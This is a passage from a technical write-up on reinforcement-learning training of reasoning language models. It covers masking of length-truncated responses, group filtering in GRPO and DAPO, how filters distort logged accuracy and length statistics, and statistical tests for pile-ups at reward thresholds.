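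Masking helped at 8,000 tokens compared with training without it, but the stage itself did little for the model's scores. AIME 2025 accuracy started at 48.4% and was 44.6% after 1,200 steps and 46.8% after 2,300. Differences between models at the end of the stage also shrank later. The AIME 2024 gap between the models trained for 1,200 and 2,300 steps fell from 1.9 points to 0.8 after the 16,000-token stage. Both runs in each later stage started from a model trained with masking, so the experiment does not show whether the early benefit of masking would have lasted.

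Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in *Part I* for two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-8B. They sampled eight responses per prompt, tested length limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens, and measured accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. In their curves, masking improves accuracy substantially at the 8,000-token limit and much less at 20,000.

With a 20,000-token limit, the masked models wrote longer responses than the unmasked ones, as expected when overrunning isn't penalized. But Liu, Liu and colleagues report that masking encouraged shorter responses when the limit was 8,000 tokens. It isn't obvious why removing a length penalty would do this, and He and colleagues saw more responses hit the limit when they used masking with a limit of about the same length.

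### Responses that repeat or never stop

Liu, Liu and colleagues searched backwards from the cut-off point for repeated text to identify responses that hit the limit because the model was stuck in a loop. They flagged a response if the repeated text exceeded a threshold. They found more repetition at 20,000 tokens than at 8,000. The flagged share of cut-off responses grew when they trained the instruction-tuned model without masking, but fell and stayed low when they trained it with masking.

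By contrast, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, found that masking brought no benefit and increased the share of responses that hit the length limit. They were developing a 14-billion-parameter model that runs Python code as it solves mathematics problems. They suggest that many of these responses were repetitive and that masking removed the signal that would have corrected them. They give no figures for this trial and present it as a practical lesson, not as evidence that masking never works.

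The two results may be compatible, because Liu, Liu and colleagues measured repetitive responses as a share of cut-off responses, not of all responses. If 50 of 100 cut-off responses are repetitive and masking adds another 100 that are not, the share falls from 50% to 25% even though the number of repetitive responses hasn't changed.

The reward for cut-off responses may also have differed. Liu, Liu and colleagues show a response that contains the right answer followed by rambling up to the length limit. Their checker still gave it a reward of 1, so training without masking could reinforce the rambling, and masking would remove that reward. Shang and colleagues describe a setup in which cut-off responses counted as failures, so masking removed a penalty instead.

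Repetition is unlikely to explain every cut-off response in rStar2-Agent. After 300 steps with an 8,000-token limit, about 10% of responses still hit the limit and accuracy had levelled off. Shang and colleagues then raised the limit to 12,000, and the score on AIME 2024 rose from 72.1% to 77.0%. Some of the gain may have come from the additional training, but the increase suggests that the lower limit had been cutting off useful reasoning.

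### Masking only some of the responses

A partial mask is meant to allow longer answers while keeping some pressure to finish. Li and colleagues compared no masking, complete masking and their conditional mask at several rates. By default, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on programming problems with an 8,000-token limit and eight responses per problem, and measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6 over four attempts.

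Higher masking rates made responses grow faster and level off closer to the length limit. They also reduced diversity, measured as the share of four-token sequences that were unique across eight responses. With heavy masking, accuracy rose quickly but peaked lower. With complete masking, it fell rapidly after the peak. Conditional masking was more stable and ended with higher accuracy than complete masking or no masking.

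Masking 30% of qualifying responses made lengths grow about as fast as masking all cut-off responses, even though a 30% rate leaves 70% of the average penalty in place. Response length therefore does not seem to change in proportion to the penalty, and even a low masking rate may have a large effect.

Li and colleagues published the comparison of masking rates as curves. Their numerical results are for a full recipe that combines conditional masking with a sampling temperature chosen to maintain diversity. They compared it with a *DAPO* baseline. Both recipes remove the KL penalty and raise the upper clipping margin, and both used a 4,000-token training limit for these LiveCodeBench v6 scores.

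| Model | Test limit | Baseline | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4,000 | 20.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8,000 | 20.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4,000 | 35.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8,000 | 36.3% | 38.7% |

The gains are larger when the model is allowed longer answers at test time. This would make sense if masking helped it use the extra length, but that effect can't be separated from the choice of temperature using this table.

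Li and colleagues also found that a very short limit early in training did lasting harm. Responses stayed shorter and less diverse after the limit increased, and accuracy did not fully recover. Experiments by He and colleagues showed no such harm. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that skipping the 8,000-token stage lowered later AIME 2025 accuracy from 56.7% to 51.8%.

The models' initial response lengths may explain this conflict. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 34.1% with a 4,000-token limit and 34.7% with 8,000, so it rarely needed the extra tokens. A short limit during training then prevents it from learning to write longer solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B already averaged about 12,500 tokens on AIME 2024, so a short limit could teach it to remove unnecessary text.

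### Does the fate of the cut-off responses explain the results?

One explanation for the mixed results is that masking helps when many cut-off responses were on the way to a correct answer and hurts when most were repetitive. To make this precise, let c be the share of a prompt's cut-off responses that would become correct with enough room. Without a length limit, the average reward on that prompt would be qa + (1 − q)c. Before division by the standard deviation, the average advantage of the responses that are now cut off would be

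$$c - \big[qa + (1-q)c\big] = q(c-a)$$

Marking these responses as wrong gives them an advantage of −qa instead, and masking gives them 0. Masking is closer to the value without a limit whenever

$$c > \frac{a}{2}$$

The same threshold applies to the finished responses if cut-off responses are masked before the mean is computed. The finished responses' average advantage is off by (1 − q)c when cut-off responses count as wrong and by (1 − q)|c − a| when they are masked.

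For the earlier group with three correct, two wrong and three cut-off responses, q is 5/8 and a is 0.6. The threshold for c is therefore 0.3.

| Share that would become correct (c) | Advantage without a limit | Marked as wrong | Masked | Closer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 | Mark as wrong |
| 0.1 | −0.31 | −0.38 | 0 | Mark as wrong |
| 0.3 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0 | Equal |
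| 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.38 | 0 | Mask |
| 0.8 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 0 | Mask |

A higher limit lets slow but successful responses finish, so those that still hit it are more likely to be stuck in loops, and c should fall. This fits the shrinking benefit of masking in both *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* and *Part I*, and the greater repetition at 20,000 tokens. But none of this evidence measures c directly, and a response that is not repetitive can still end in a wrong answer.

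Another explanation is the gap between the training and test limits. If a model is trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens and tested with a limit of 32,000, many responses that were cut off in training would have had room to finish in the test. If both limits are 32,000, those responses would be cut off in the test too, so counting them as wrong trains the model to finish within the test limit. This explanation also fits the results of Liu, Yang and colleagues, including the smaller AIME gap when they raised the test limit to 64,000.

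Neither explanation accounts for the conflicting results at 8,000 tokens, where He and colleagues found no benefit from masking and Liu, Yang and colleagues found a clear one. Both groups started from models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested at 32,000 tokens. In He and colleagues' experiments, 40% of responses exceeded the limit, compared with 30% in the other group's, so masking should have had more effect. The order of masking and averaging also cannot explain the difference on its own, because He and colleagues tried both orders.

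The training problems may have contributed to the difference in results. In their first stage, Liu, Yang and colleagues used relatively easy questions, most of which R1 could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. A model that usually solves such questions might still reach the right answer after a long detour, which would make c high. In the other project, He and colleagues removed the problems that their starting model always or never solved. The two projects also used different starting models and update schedules, so the cause remains unclear.

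A cut-off response can also be on the way to a correct answer but much longer than necessary. Penalising it treats it as wrong, but may teach the model to reach the same answer in fewer tokens. This seems to have happened in Skywork-OR1, where responses fell from 12,500 to 5,400 tokens without a loss of accuracy. A high value of c therefore shows that the penalty is inaccurate, but not that it will lower the final score.

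*DAPO* reports a six-point gain from overlong filtering, based on single runs. This gain does not fit the pattern either, since the limit was at least 16,000 tokens. The advice in *Part I* is also inconsistent with one of its results. Liu, Liu and colleagues leave masking out of their recipe, Lite PPO, on the grounds that it typically restricts small models' ability to produce long, complex answers, but masking made responses longer in their 20,000-token experiment.

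### Checking a sample before choosing

A developer can estimate c by letting the model continue some of its cut-off responses. The procedure below is a proposal based on the calculation above and is not an established test.

1. Find groups that contain at least one correct response and at least one cut-off response. In groups with no correct response, neither marking nor masking creates an advantage.
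2. Pick one cut-off response at random from each of about 200 such groups. Set aside any that had already given a final answer, because their problem is a failure to stop.
3. Have the same version of the model continue each remaining response from its last token, with the same sampling settings, up to four times the training limit.
4. Check the completed answers. The share that are correct is the estimate of c. Count responses that still do not finish as incorrect, but record them separately.
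5. Generate a fresh group of responses to each of the same prompts at the original limit, and calculate the accuracy of those that finish. This is the estimate of a.
6. Compare c with a/2.

Continuing a cut-off response gives the same distribution of answers as setting a higher limit from the start, provided the prompt does not mention the limit. Step 5 needs fresh groups because the original groups were selected for having a correct answer, which exaggerates their accuracy. Using the same prompts matters because cut-off responses come disproportionately from hard problems, so comparing them with all finished responses would make c look too low.

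With 200 responses and a true c of 0.3, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Continuing the responses from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens takes at most 4.8 million tokens. For comparison, one step in the masking experiment by He and colleagues generated 4,096 responses, or about 20 million tokens if they averaged 5,000 each. Generating the fresh groups takes additional tokens, but the developer needs to run the check only occasionally.

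| Result | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| c is clearly above a/2, and the finished model will have a higher limit | Mask, and monitor the share of cut-off responses |
| c is clearly below a/2 | Mark as wrong |
| c is close to a/2 | Mark as wrong, which keeps responses shorter |
| Many continued responses are still making progress at the higher limit | Raise the training limit if the budget allows |
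| The finished model will have the same limit as in training | Mark as wrong or use a soft penalty |
| Many cut-off responses had already given a correct answer | Stop rewarding them as correct |

If masking before the mean increases the share of cut-off responses, masking after the mean restores some pressure to finish. A developer who mainly wants a model that is cheap to run has reason to mark cut-off responses as wrong even when c is high, given the savings He and colleagues achieved.

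An automatic repetition detector cannot replace checking the continued answers. Shang and colleagues tried to reduce repetition by selecting fewer correct responses with repeated word sequences, and the model's reasoning scores fell. The detector had flagged useful work as repetition, such as two similar pieces of code that the model ran with different inputs to verify a result.

The estimate also goes out of date as the model changes. In the experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues, loops made up a growing share of cut-off responses during training without masking, so a model that passes the threshold for masking at the start may fall below it later. A developer should repeat the check after changing the length limit and whenever the share of cut-off responses changes sharply.

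## How the filters reshape the rewards and lengths in the logs

Developers monitor a training run through its logged accuracy, response length and share of cut-off responses. If the program computes these after filtering, they describe only the responses that the filters kept, which can differ greatly from the full set the model wrote. The binomial distribution gives the size of the difference for accuracy, and a similar calculation gives it for length.

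### A binomial distribution without its ends

For a prompt with pass rate p, the number of correct responses in a group, k, follows a binomial distribution. The filter removes the groups with k = 0 and k = G. The remaining probabilities add up to the chance of a mixed group, and dividing by that chance makes them total 1 again:

$$P(k \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{\binom{G}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{G-k}}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, G-1$$

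The symbol in large brackets is the number of ways to choose which k of the G responses are correct.

If the pass rates in a training set are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each group has eight responses, then across the set every count of correct responses from 0 to 8 is equally likely, at 11.1%. The filter removes the groups with 0 or 8 correct, so the histogram of kept groups is flat from 1 to 7, at 14.3% each. The average accuracy stays at 0.50, but the standard deviation of group accuracy falls from 0.32 to 0.25.

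The filter removes every group whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, but it thins out prompts only gradually as their underlying pass rates approach 0 or 1. Prompts with pass rates below 0.05 supply 5% of all groups and 1.1% of the kept ones, because even a very hard prompt sometimes produces a mixed group.

For a single hard prompt, the filter also moves the average. These are the shares for p = 0.1 and groups of eight:

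| Correct responses (k) | All groups | Kept groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0% | – |
| 1 | 38.3% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 26.1% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 to 7 | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | – |

Groups with no correct answers are the most common in the full record but are absent from the filtered record, where two-thirds of the groups have the lowest remaining value. Each remaining share grows by the same factor, 1.76, so the shape of the histogram between the edges does not change.

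The average accuracy of kept groups has a simple formula. All-wrong groups contribute nothing to the overall average of p, and all-correct groups contribute p^G. Mixed groups supply the rest, so

$$\text{average accuracy of kept groups} = \frac{p - p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

At p = 0.1 and G = 8, the kept accuracy is 0.176. The table lists values for other pass rates and group sizes.

| True pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
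|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Filtering out unanimous groups moves every pass rate towards 0.5, and the effect is stronger with smaller groups. Each kept group has at least one correct and one wrong response, so its accuracy always lies between 1/G and 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. With groups of eight, the accuracy of the kept batch cannot exceed 0.875, however good the model becomes.

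The filter also raises the average standard deviation of rewards within groups. At p = 0.1, the average is 0.21 over all groups of eight and 0.37 over the kept ones. If a developer turns on the filter halfway through a run, this average jumps at that step even though the model is the same.

### A model that improves faster than its log

As a model improves, the pass rates of its prompts rise from the low end of the range to the high end, and most of this change happens where the filter removes the most groups. Suppose a training set contains hard prompts with a pass rate of 0.05, medium ones at 0.5 and easy ones at 0.95, and many of the hard prompts become easy during training with groups of eight.

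| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, medium and easy prompts | 40%, 20%, 40% | 10%, 20%, 70% |
| True accuracy | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| All-wrong groups | 26.6% | 6.7% |
| All-correct groups | 26.6% | 46.5% |
| Mixed groups | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Kept-batch accuracy | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The model gains 27 percentage points, but the kept batch shows a gain of only 15. The share of mixed groups doesn't reveal the larger gain because it stays the same, as all-wrong groups fall by exactly as much as all-correct groups rise. Logging the two kinds of unanimous group separately would show the improvement, but their combined share is 53.2% at both times.

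They also let a developer recover the true figure. If m is the share of mixed groups and u the share of all-correct groups, both counted before filtering, then

$$\text{raw accuracy} = m \times \text{kept-batch accuracy} + u$$

For the later stage, this gives 0.468 × 0.652 + 0.465 = 0.77. The formula works for any mixture of prompts if the groups are the same size and the program keeps every mixed group. If the program discards surplus mixed groups to fit the batch, the result is an estimate.

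Kept-batch accuracy can fall while the model improves. Suppose half the prompts stay at a pass rate of 0.1 and the other half rise from 0.8 to 0.99. True accuracy rises from 45% to 54.5%. But only 8% of groups are mixed at a pass rate of 0.99, compared with 83% at 0.8, so the filter removes most groups from the improved prompts and the kept batch consists mainly of hard ones. Kept-batch accuracy drops from 52% to 26%. A developer who watched only this curve might stop the run or lower the learning rate even though the model was improving.

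### Why training rewards from different runs do not compare

Two runs with equally good models can have different training accuracies in their logs because their filters differ. The table shows the effect of several filters on the two sets of prompts from the example above.

| Filter | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Discard unanimous groups of 8, with or without a refill from the pool | 0.50 | 0.65 |
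| Discard unanimous groups of 16 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Redraw each prompt until its group of 8 is mixed | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Keep groups of 8 with one to four correct responses | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Dynamic sampling and drop-only filtering share a row because refilling from the same pool changes how many groups are kept but not their expected make-up. Redrawing gives a higher figure because the batch then includes every easy prompt. The band in the last row, which Zhang and Stratos use, excludes every group with more than half its answers correct, so its average cannot exceed 0.5.

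Increasing the group size from 8 to 16 on this training set would raise the later training accuracy from 0.65 to 0.71 even if the larger groups taught the model nothing extra. On a set of mostly hard prompts, the same increase would lower that accuracy. In both cases, the difference can't be used to tell which run produced the better model.

The group filter doesn't affect raw accuracy, which is computed over every response the model wrote, but raw accuracy does depend on which prompts the program samples. If the program retired the prompts with 0.95 accuracy in the later stage, raw accuracy on the remaining ones would be 0.35 instead of 0.77. Methods that predict difficulty and skip prompts before generation have a similar effect. A fixed set of test prompts, with the same length limit and number of attempts for every model, gives a fair comparison. A developer can draw this set from the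 training prompts to measure learning on them, or from new problems to measure how well that learning carries over.

Rewards also come on different scales. *DAPO* gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, so a group accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to an average reward of 0.5. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes a setting that converts rewards of 0 and 1 to this scale, and a log can show values from before or after the conversion. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for keeping a model's choices varied during training, uses 0 and 1 but adds 0.05 if the response ends with a boxed answer. If every response did, an average reward of 0.50 would mean an accuracy of 0.45.

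The share of unanimous groups depends on how many responses the developer samples per prompt. *DAPO* plots the share of prompts with every answer correct, which rises during training. According to Bay and Yearick, this share was measured with 32 responses per prompt, while the training groups had 16. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.95 gets 16 correct answers out of 16 in 44% of cases, but 32 out of 32 in only 19%. The plotted share is therefore lower than the share of groups the filter discarded as all correct.

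Bay and Yearick reproduced the shape of that curve by gradually raising the pass rates in Big-Math, with one adjustable setting for the speed. The curve rises as the model learns to solve more prompts and levels off because the outcomes on some prompts remain uncertain. Their calculation accounts for 92% of the variation in the plotted points. A general-purpose curve with two adjustable settings accounts for 98%, so, as they acknowledge, the good match does not confirm their explanation.

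The logged share of mixed groups also depends on whether the program counts groups before or after filtering. Ellison and colleagues count all the groups their model generated. For mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they report that 45.8% were mixed without a filter and 47.1% with dynamic sampling. Counting after the filter would have given 100% for dynamic sampling, because only mixed groups reached the update.

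The small rise of 1.3 points in the share of mixed groups is unexpected, because this version of dynamic sampling gives the extra groups to prompts that keep coming out unanimous, which should lower the share for any given model. Training with dynamic sampling probably produced a different model, one that solves more of the prompts only some of the time, though the rise could also be partly chance.

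### Lengths at the limit and lengths that vanish

In a histogram of the raw response lengths, responses cut off at the length limit form a tall bar there. Masking these responses from the loss removes the bar only if the program also excludes them from its statistics.

Let U be the limit and q the share of responses that finish. The two averages are linked by

$$\text{raw average length} = q \times \text{average length of finished responses} + (1-q)\,U$$

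A simple model shows how far each average can drift from the length the model would have written without a limit. Suppose that the chance of stopping is the same at every token. Lengths then follow an exponential distribution, and if θ is the average without a limit,

$$\text{raw average} = \theta\left(1-e^{-U/\theta}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{finished average} = \theta - \frac{U}{e^{U/\theta}-1}$$

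With a limit of 8,000 tokens, these formulas give:

| Average without a limit | Share cut off | Raw average | Average of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 14% | 3,460 | 2,750 |
| 8,000 | 37% | 5,060 | 3,340 |
| 16,000 | 61% | 6,300 | 3,670 |

As the model's natural length quadruples, the raw average rises by 82% and the finished average by only 33%. In this example, the finished average can never exceed 4,000 tokens, half the limit. Real response lengths tend to cluster around a typical value instead of following this curve, which changes the numbers but not which columns are larger.

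Changing the limit shifts both averages even if the model stays the same. If the natural average is 8,000 tokens and the developer raises the limit from 8,000 to 16,000, the raw average rises from 5,060 to 6,920 and the finished average from 3,340 to 5,500. When a new training stage raises the limit, an initial jump in length is therefore expected and is not evidence that the model has learned to reason for longer.

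The median of the raw lengths is more robust. As long as fewer than half the responses hit the limit, the middle response is a finished one, so its length is exact. If responses would average 8,000 tokens without a limit, the median is about 5,550 with or without the 8,000-token limit. Once the program removes the cut-off responses, the median falls to 3,040.

When prompts differ in difficulty, the average over finished responses can move in the wrong direction. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens. Half the prompts are easy, with responses of 2,000 tokens and 90% accuracy, and half are hard, with responses of 7,000 tokens and 40% accuracy. If the model then starts writing 9,000 tokens on every hard prompt, none of those responses finish. The average length of finished responses falls from 4,500 to 2,000 tokens and their accuracy rises from 65% to 90%, even though the model is writing more and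 solving fewer prompts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average length | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Average length of finished responses | 4,500 | 2,000 |
| Raw accuracy, with cut-off responses counted as wrong | 65% | 45% |
| Accuracy of finished responses | 65% | 90% |

The model writes more and reaches fewer answers within the length limit. It appears much briefer and more accurate when only finished responses are counted, because the share of responses cut off has risen from zero to 50%. That increase explains the other four figures.

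Yang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a limit of 3,072 tokens and logged the share of responses that hit the limit. The share was about a tenth at the start, then fell quickly and stayed low. They conclude that uncontrolled growth in length is unlikely to explain the model's later gains, which they could not have inferred from the finished responses alone.

The same fall also lowers the raw average length, even if finished responses don't get shorter. For example, if finished responses average 1,000 tokens and a tenth of all responses hit the limit, the raw average is 1,207 tokens. It falls towards 1,000 as fewer responses hit the limit. Responses became shorter at first under all the methods Yang and colleagues compared, so part of that drop may be the model learning to finish within the limit.

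### The bend where the length penalty begins

Soft overlong punishment removes nothing from the record, but it changes the reward for a given answer. With *DAPO*'s settings, a plot of average reward against response length bends at 16,384 tokens, where the penalty starts. Suppose that finished responses are correct 60% of the time at every length:

| Response length | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
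| Up to 16,384 tokens | 60% | +0.20 |
| 18,432 tokens | 60% | −0.30 |
| Just under 20,480 tokens | 60% | −0.80 |
| Cut off at 20,480 tokens | 0% | −2.00 |

The reward is flat up to 16,384 tokens, then falls linearly, and then drops by a further 1.2 at the limit, where cut-off responses count as wrong. Accuracy has no bend at 16,384 tokens in this example, but a plot of reward alone could suggest that reasoning gets worse beyond that length.

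The penalty can also hide gains in accuracy. If accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, the average correctness reward rises from 0 to +0.10. But if 20% of responses meanwhile move into the penalty interval and lose 0.5 on average, the penalty subtracts 0.10 and the logged reward stays at zero. Conversely, if the model only learns to stop sooner, the logged reward rises with no gain in accuracy. Plotting the correctness reward and the penalty separately shows which one changed.

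The model also responds to the penalty. If it learns to finish before 16,384 tokens, fewer responses will fall in the interval above that length and more will fall just below it. Unlike the missing tail after masking, this shift reflects a real change in the lengths the model generates, and it should develop over many updates rather than appear as soon as the developer changes a setting.

### How the group filter changes the length histogram

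Filtering on accuracy also changes the lengths in the kept batch, because accuracy and length are related. If every response in a group hits the length limit, all of them are wrong, so the filter always removes the group. It also removes many groups of short, correct answers to easy prompts. The share of responses at the limit can therefore rise or fall.

In the earlier example with hard, medium and easy prompts, suppose that half of all wrong answers are cut-off responses. Early in training, cut-off responses make up 25% of both the raw responses and the kept batch. In the later stage, they make up 11.5% of the raw responses but 17.4% of the kept batch, because the filter has removed so many easy groups. The cut-off rate therefore falls by more than half in the raw responses but by less than a third in the kept batch. On a training set with only hard prompts at p = 0.1, the filter instead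 lowers the share from 45% to 41%.

Masking cut-off responses before computing a group's mean accuracy changes the accuracy histogram. If all eight responses in a group finish, its accuracy can be 1/8, 2/8 and so on. If only three finish, a mixed group can have an accuracy of 1/3 or 2/3. A batch with many cut-off responses therefore has extra bars between the usual ones and fewer near 0 and 1. Some software also requires exactly G responses per group to calculate group statistics, and it can fail or mix responses from different prompts when masking leaves groups of unequal size.

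### Difficulty labels from an uneven record

Many recipes use a prompt's past results to decide whether to sample it again. If the program saves only the groups that pass the filter, it records the fewest results for the prompts whose difficulty is hardest to measure. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* shows how uneven the record can be. The study trained a half-billion-parameter model on 1,023 mathematics problems, in five separate runs with groups of eight, and tracked three classes of prompt that earlier research had labelled easy, learnable and unlearnable.

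| Class | Mixed groups per prompt in each run | Rise in reward per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.26 | 0.380 |
| Learnable | 3.13 | 0.112 |
| "Unlearnable" | 2.14 | 0.042 |

Each run was configured to go through the data 12 times, so the hardest class produced a mixed group on about 18% of its visits, versus 44% for the easy class. Performance on the "unlearnable" prompts did improve, at roughly a third of the rate for the learnable ones.

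Hard prompts also look easier in the kept groups. With groups of eight, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 has an average accuracy of 0.134 in its kept groups, nearly seven times its pass rate. The study defines a hard prompt as one with a pass rate of 0.1 or less, but no prompt could meet that definition based on its kept groups alone, because each has at least one correct response and therefore an accuracy of at least 0.125.

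The study compares the three classes by the slope of their rewards, which is more reliable than the last recorded value, but filtering can distort the slope too. When a pass rate rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the average accuracy in kept groups of eight rises only from 0.129 to 0.149, about half the true increase. Slopes calculated only from kept groups will therefore be too low for very hard prompts.

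The study's measurements of 1/σ, the factor by which GRPO scales the rewards in each mixed group, also support the truncated binomial. The average was 2.84 for the "unlearnable" class. The formula for kept groups gives 2.90 at a pass rate of 0.05 and 2.77 at 0.1, so the observed average is consistent with hard prompts whose kept groups mostly contain a single correct answer.

Uneven filtering does not fully explain why these prompts improve slowly. Each of the 156 examined contributed at least one mixed group across the five runs, and 35 of them contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt but still improved slowly. Their correct responses may have been poor examples to learn from, but this could not be checked because the text of the responses was not saved.

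Keeping the unanimous groups in the record removes the bias, but the samples are still small. With a raw group of eight responses, a prompt counts as hard under the 0.1 threshold only if none of them is correct. This happens 43% of the time for a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.1, and 17% of the time for one with a true pass rate of 0.2.

The study measured how repeatable such labels are by choosing two sets of hard prompts from independent samples of the same model, then dividing the number of prompts in both sets by the number in at least one. Under its statistical model, this overlap is 0.63 with eight responses per prompt, 0.73 with 16 and 0.80 with about 40. An overlap of 0.90 would take an estimated 242 responses per prompt, which is beyond the 128 used to fit the model. In later tests of two predictions, the overlap was about 0.03 higher than predicted both times. The required numbers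 of responses depend on how many prompts lie near the threshold, so they do not carry over directly to other models or training sets.

Combining several noisy labels can compound their errors. The original procedure started with 292 candidate prompts and excluded any that earned no reward for the whole of at least one of the five runs, which left 74. Excluding only those that earned no reward in all five runs left 228. Of the 218 prompts that the stricter rule excluded, the model solved 116 at least once when later given 128 attempts at each. A developer who wants to retire impossible prompts should therefore add up the correct and total responses across visits rather than count how many times a prompt has failed a test.

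The length limit can also affect the labels, though here it mostly did not. The limit cut off 9.6% of the model's responses at 1,024 tokens and 3.2% at 5,120 tokens. The sets of hard prompts at the two limits had an overlap of 0.90, about the same as for two samples at a single limit. But for a model three times as large, 79% of responses had no readable answer under the study's limit, and 66% of the prompts were labeled hard. The study excluded this result from its validation because the labels largely reflected the limit.

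### What common libraries record

A logged statistic can describe either the raw responses or only the batch kept after filtering, depending on where the code computes it. The metric's name rarely makes clear which.

In verl's *DAPO* recipe, averages computed after the filter cover only the groups that pass it. The reward already includes the length penalty by then, so its average combines correctness and length. The values missing from the ends of the histogram are those of the metric the developer chose for the filter. If that metric is accuracy, length penalties make the gaps less distinct in the histogram of total rewards.

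The manual for Swift, the library also known as ms-swift, lists several useful metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| `reward/{reward_func_name}/mean` | Average of one reward function over all completions | Separates correctness from the length penalty if each has its own function |
| `reward` | Average after weighting and adding the reward functions | Mixes correctness with any penalties |
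| `reward_std` | Spread within each group, averaged over groups | Unanimous groups lower it, and filtering raises it |
| `frac_reward_zero_std` | Share of the generation batch in groups with no spread | Combines all-correct and all-wrong groups |
| `completions/clipped_ratio` | Share of responses cut off at the limit | Shows the size of the pile at the limit |

"All completions" could mean everything the model wrote or only what remains after resampling, so a developer who uses dynamic sampling should check which one is meant. Hugging Face's TRL library reports similar metrics, plus the average length of responses that finished. With both averages and the share of cut-off responses, a developer can tell whether a change in average length comes from the length of finished responses or from the number cut off at the length limit.

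A test with artificial data shows whether any library computes its logged averages before or after filtering. The reward test uses one group of eight correct responses and another with two correct and six wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. The logged average is 0.625 if the library computes it before filtering and 0.25 if it does so afterwards. The length test uses a group with both correct and wrong responses, where half the responses finish at 1,000 tokens and the other half are cut off at 8,000. The average is 4,500 if the log includes the cut-off responses and 1,000 if it leaves them out.

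If the library reports only the kept batch, the developer can add a few lines of code before the filter to save each group's prompt, size and number of correct responses, along with each response's length and whether it finished. This data takes up little space compared with the text of the responses, and the program already has it when it decides which groups to discard.

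## Checking whether an edge comes from a filter or from the model

When a reward changes at a fixed threshold, training can push outputs just past it. Suppose a recipe gives a bonus for correct answers under 1,000 tokens. An answer of 1,010 tokens needs only a small cut to get the bonus, while one of 3,000 needs a different approach. After many updates, lengths may cluster just below 1,000 and thin out just above it. This pattern is evidence that the model's outputs have adapted to the threshold. But filters also leave edges, and an auditor can't tell from a histogram alone where an edge came from.

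Economists face a similar problem with tax brackets and eligibility rules, and two of their methods also work for response lengths. Group accuracy needs a different approach because it takes so few values.

### Testing for a jump at a threshold

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, introduces the idea with a drug trial. A doctor randomly assigns patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a heart drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If patients find out, some will move to room A, and the crowding there will show that they moved. With a threshold, the equivalent sign is surprisingly many cases just on the favourable side and too few just on the other.

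The test compares the density of cases just below the threshold, f₋, with the density just above it, f₊:

1. Draw a histogram with very narrow bars, none of which straddles the threshold.
2. On each side separately, fit a straight line to the heights of the bars within a distance h of the threshold, giving the nearest bars the most weight.
3. Take the height at which each line meets the threshold, and subtract the logarithms.

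With n cases in total, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat\theta = \ln \hat f_+ - \ln \hat f_-, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{24}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{nh}\left(\frac{1}{\hat f_+}+\frac{1}{\hat f_-}\right)}$$

If the density is roughly flat on each side, nhf₊ is the number of cases within h above the threshold. Suppose 1,500 responses fall in the 500 tokens below a threshold and 1,000 in the 500 tokens above. The estimated jump is ln(1,000/1,500) = −0.41, and its standard error is √(4.8 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,500)) = 0.09. The jump is 4.5 standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

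In McCrary's simulations, the test detected a jump in about 4 to 7% of data sets that had none. On real data, it detected no jump at the winning threshold in US House elections, where nobody can control the vote share precisely. It found strong evidence of a jump in House votes on bills, where members can trade votes in advance.

Response lengths are whole numbers, so each bar should cover a whole number of tokens. *DAPO*'s length penalty begins above 16,384 tokens, so the threshold belongs between 16,384 and 16,385. The standard error assumes that responses are independent, but responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. Resampling whole prompts and repeating the estimate gives a more realistic standard error.

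The test can miss manipulation that runs in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers who fail some students who had just passed an exam and pass an equal number who had just failed. The number of students on each side of the pass mark stays the same, so the test detects nothing. In training, a length penalty may shorten some responses while the correctness reward lengthens others, and the two effects can cancel out at the threshold.

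A filter that removed half the responses above some length would also produce a jump, so the test should use raw responses. The test doesn't work at the length limit itself because no responses are longer than the limit.

### Measuring a pile-up

Soft overlong punishment is harder to detect because the reward changes slope at the threshold instead of jumping. The model also samples its tokens at random, so it can't stop at an exact length. Any effect of the penalty is likely to be a broad hump in the length distribution near the threshold, and there may be no jump.

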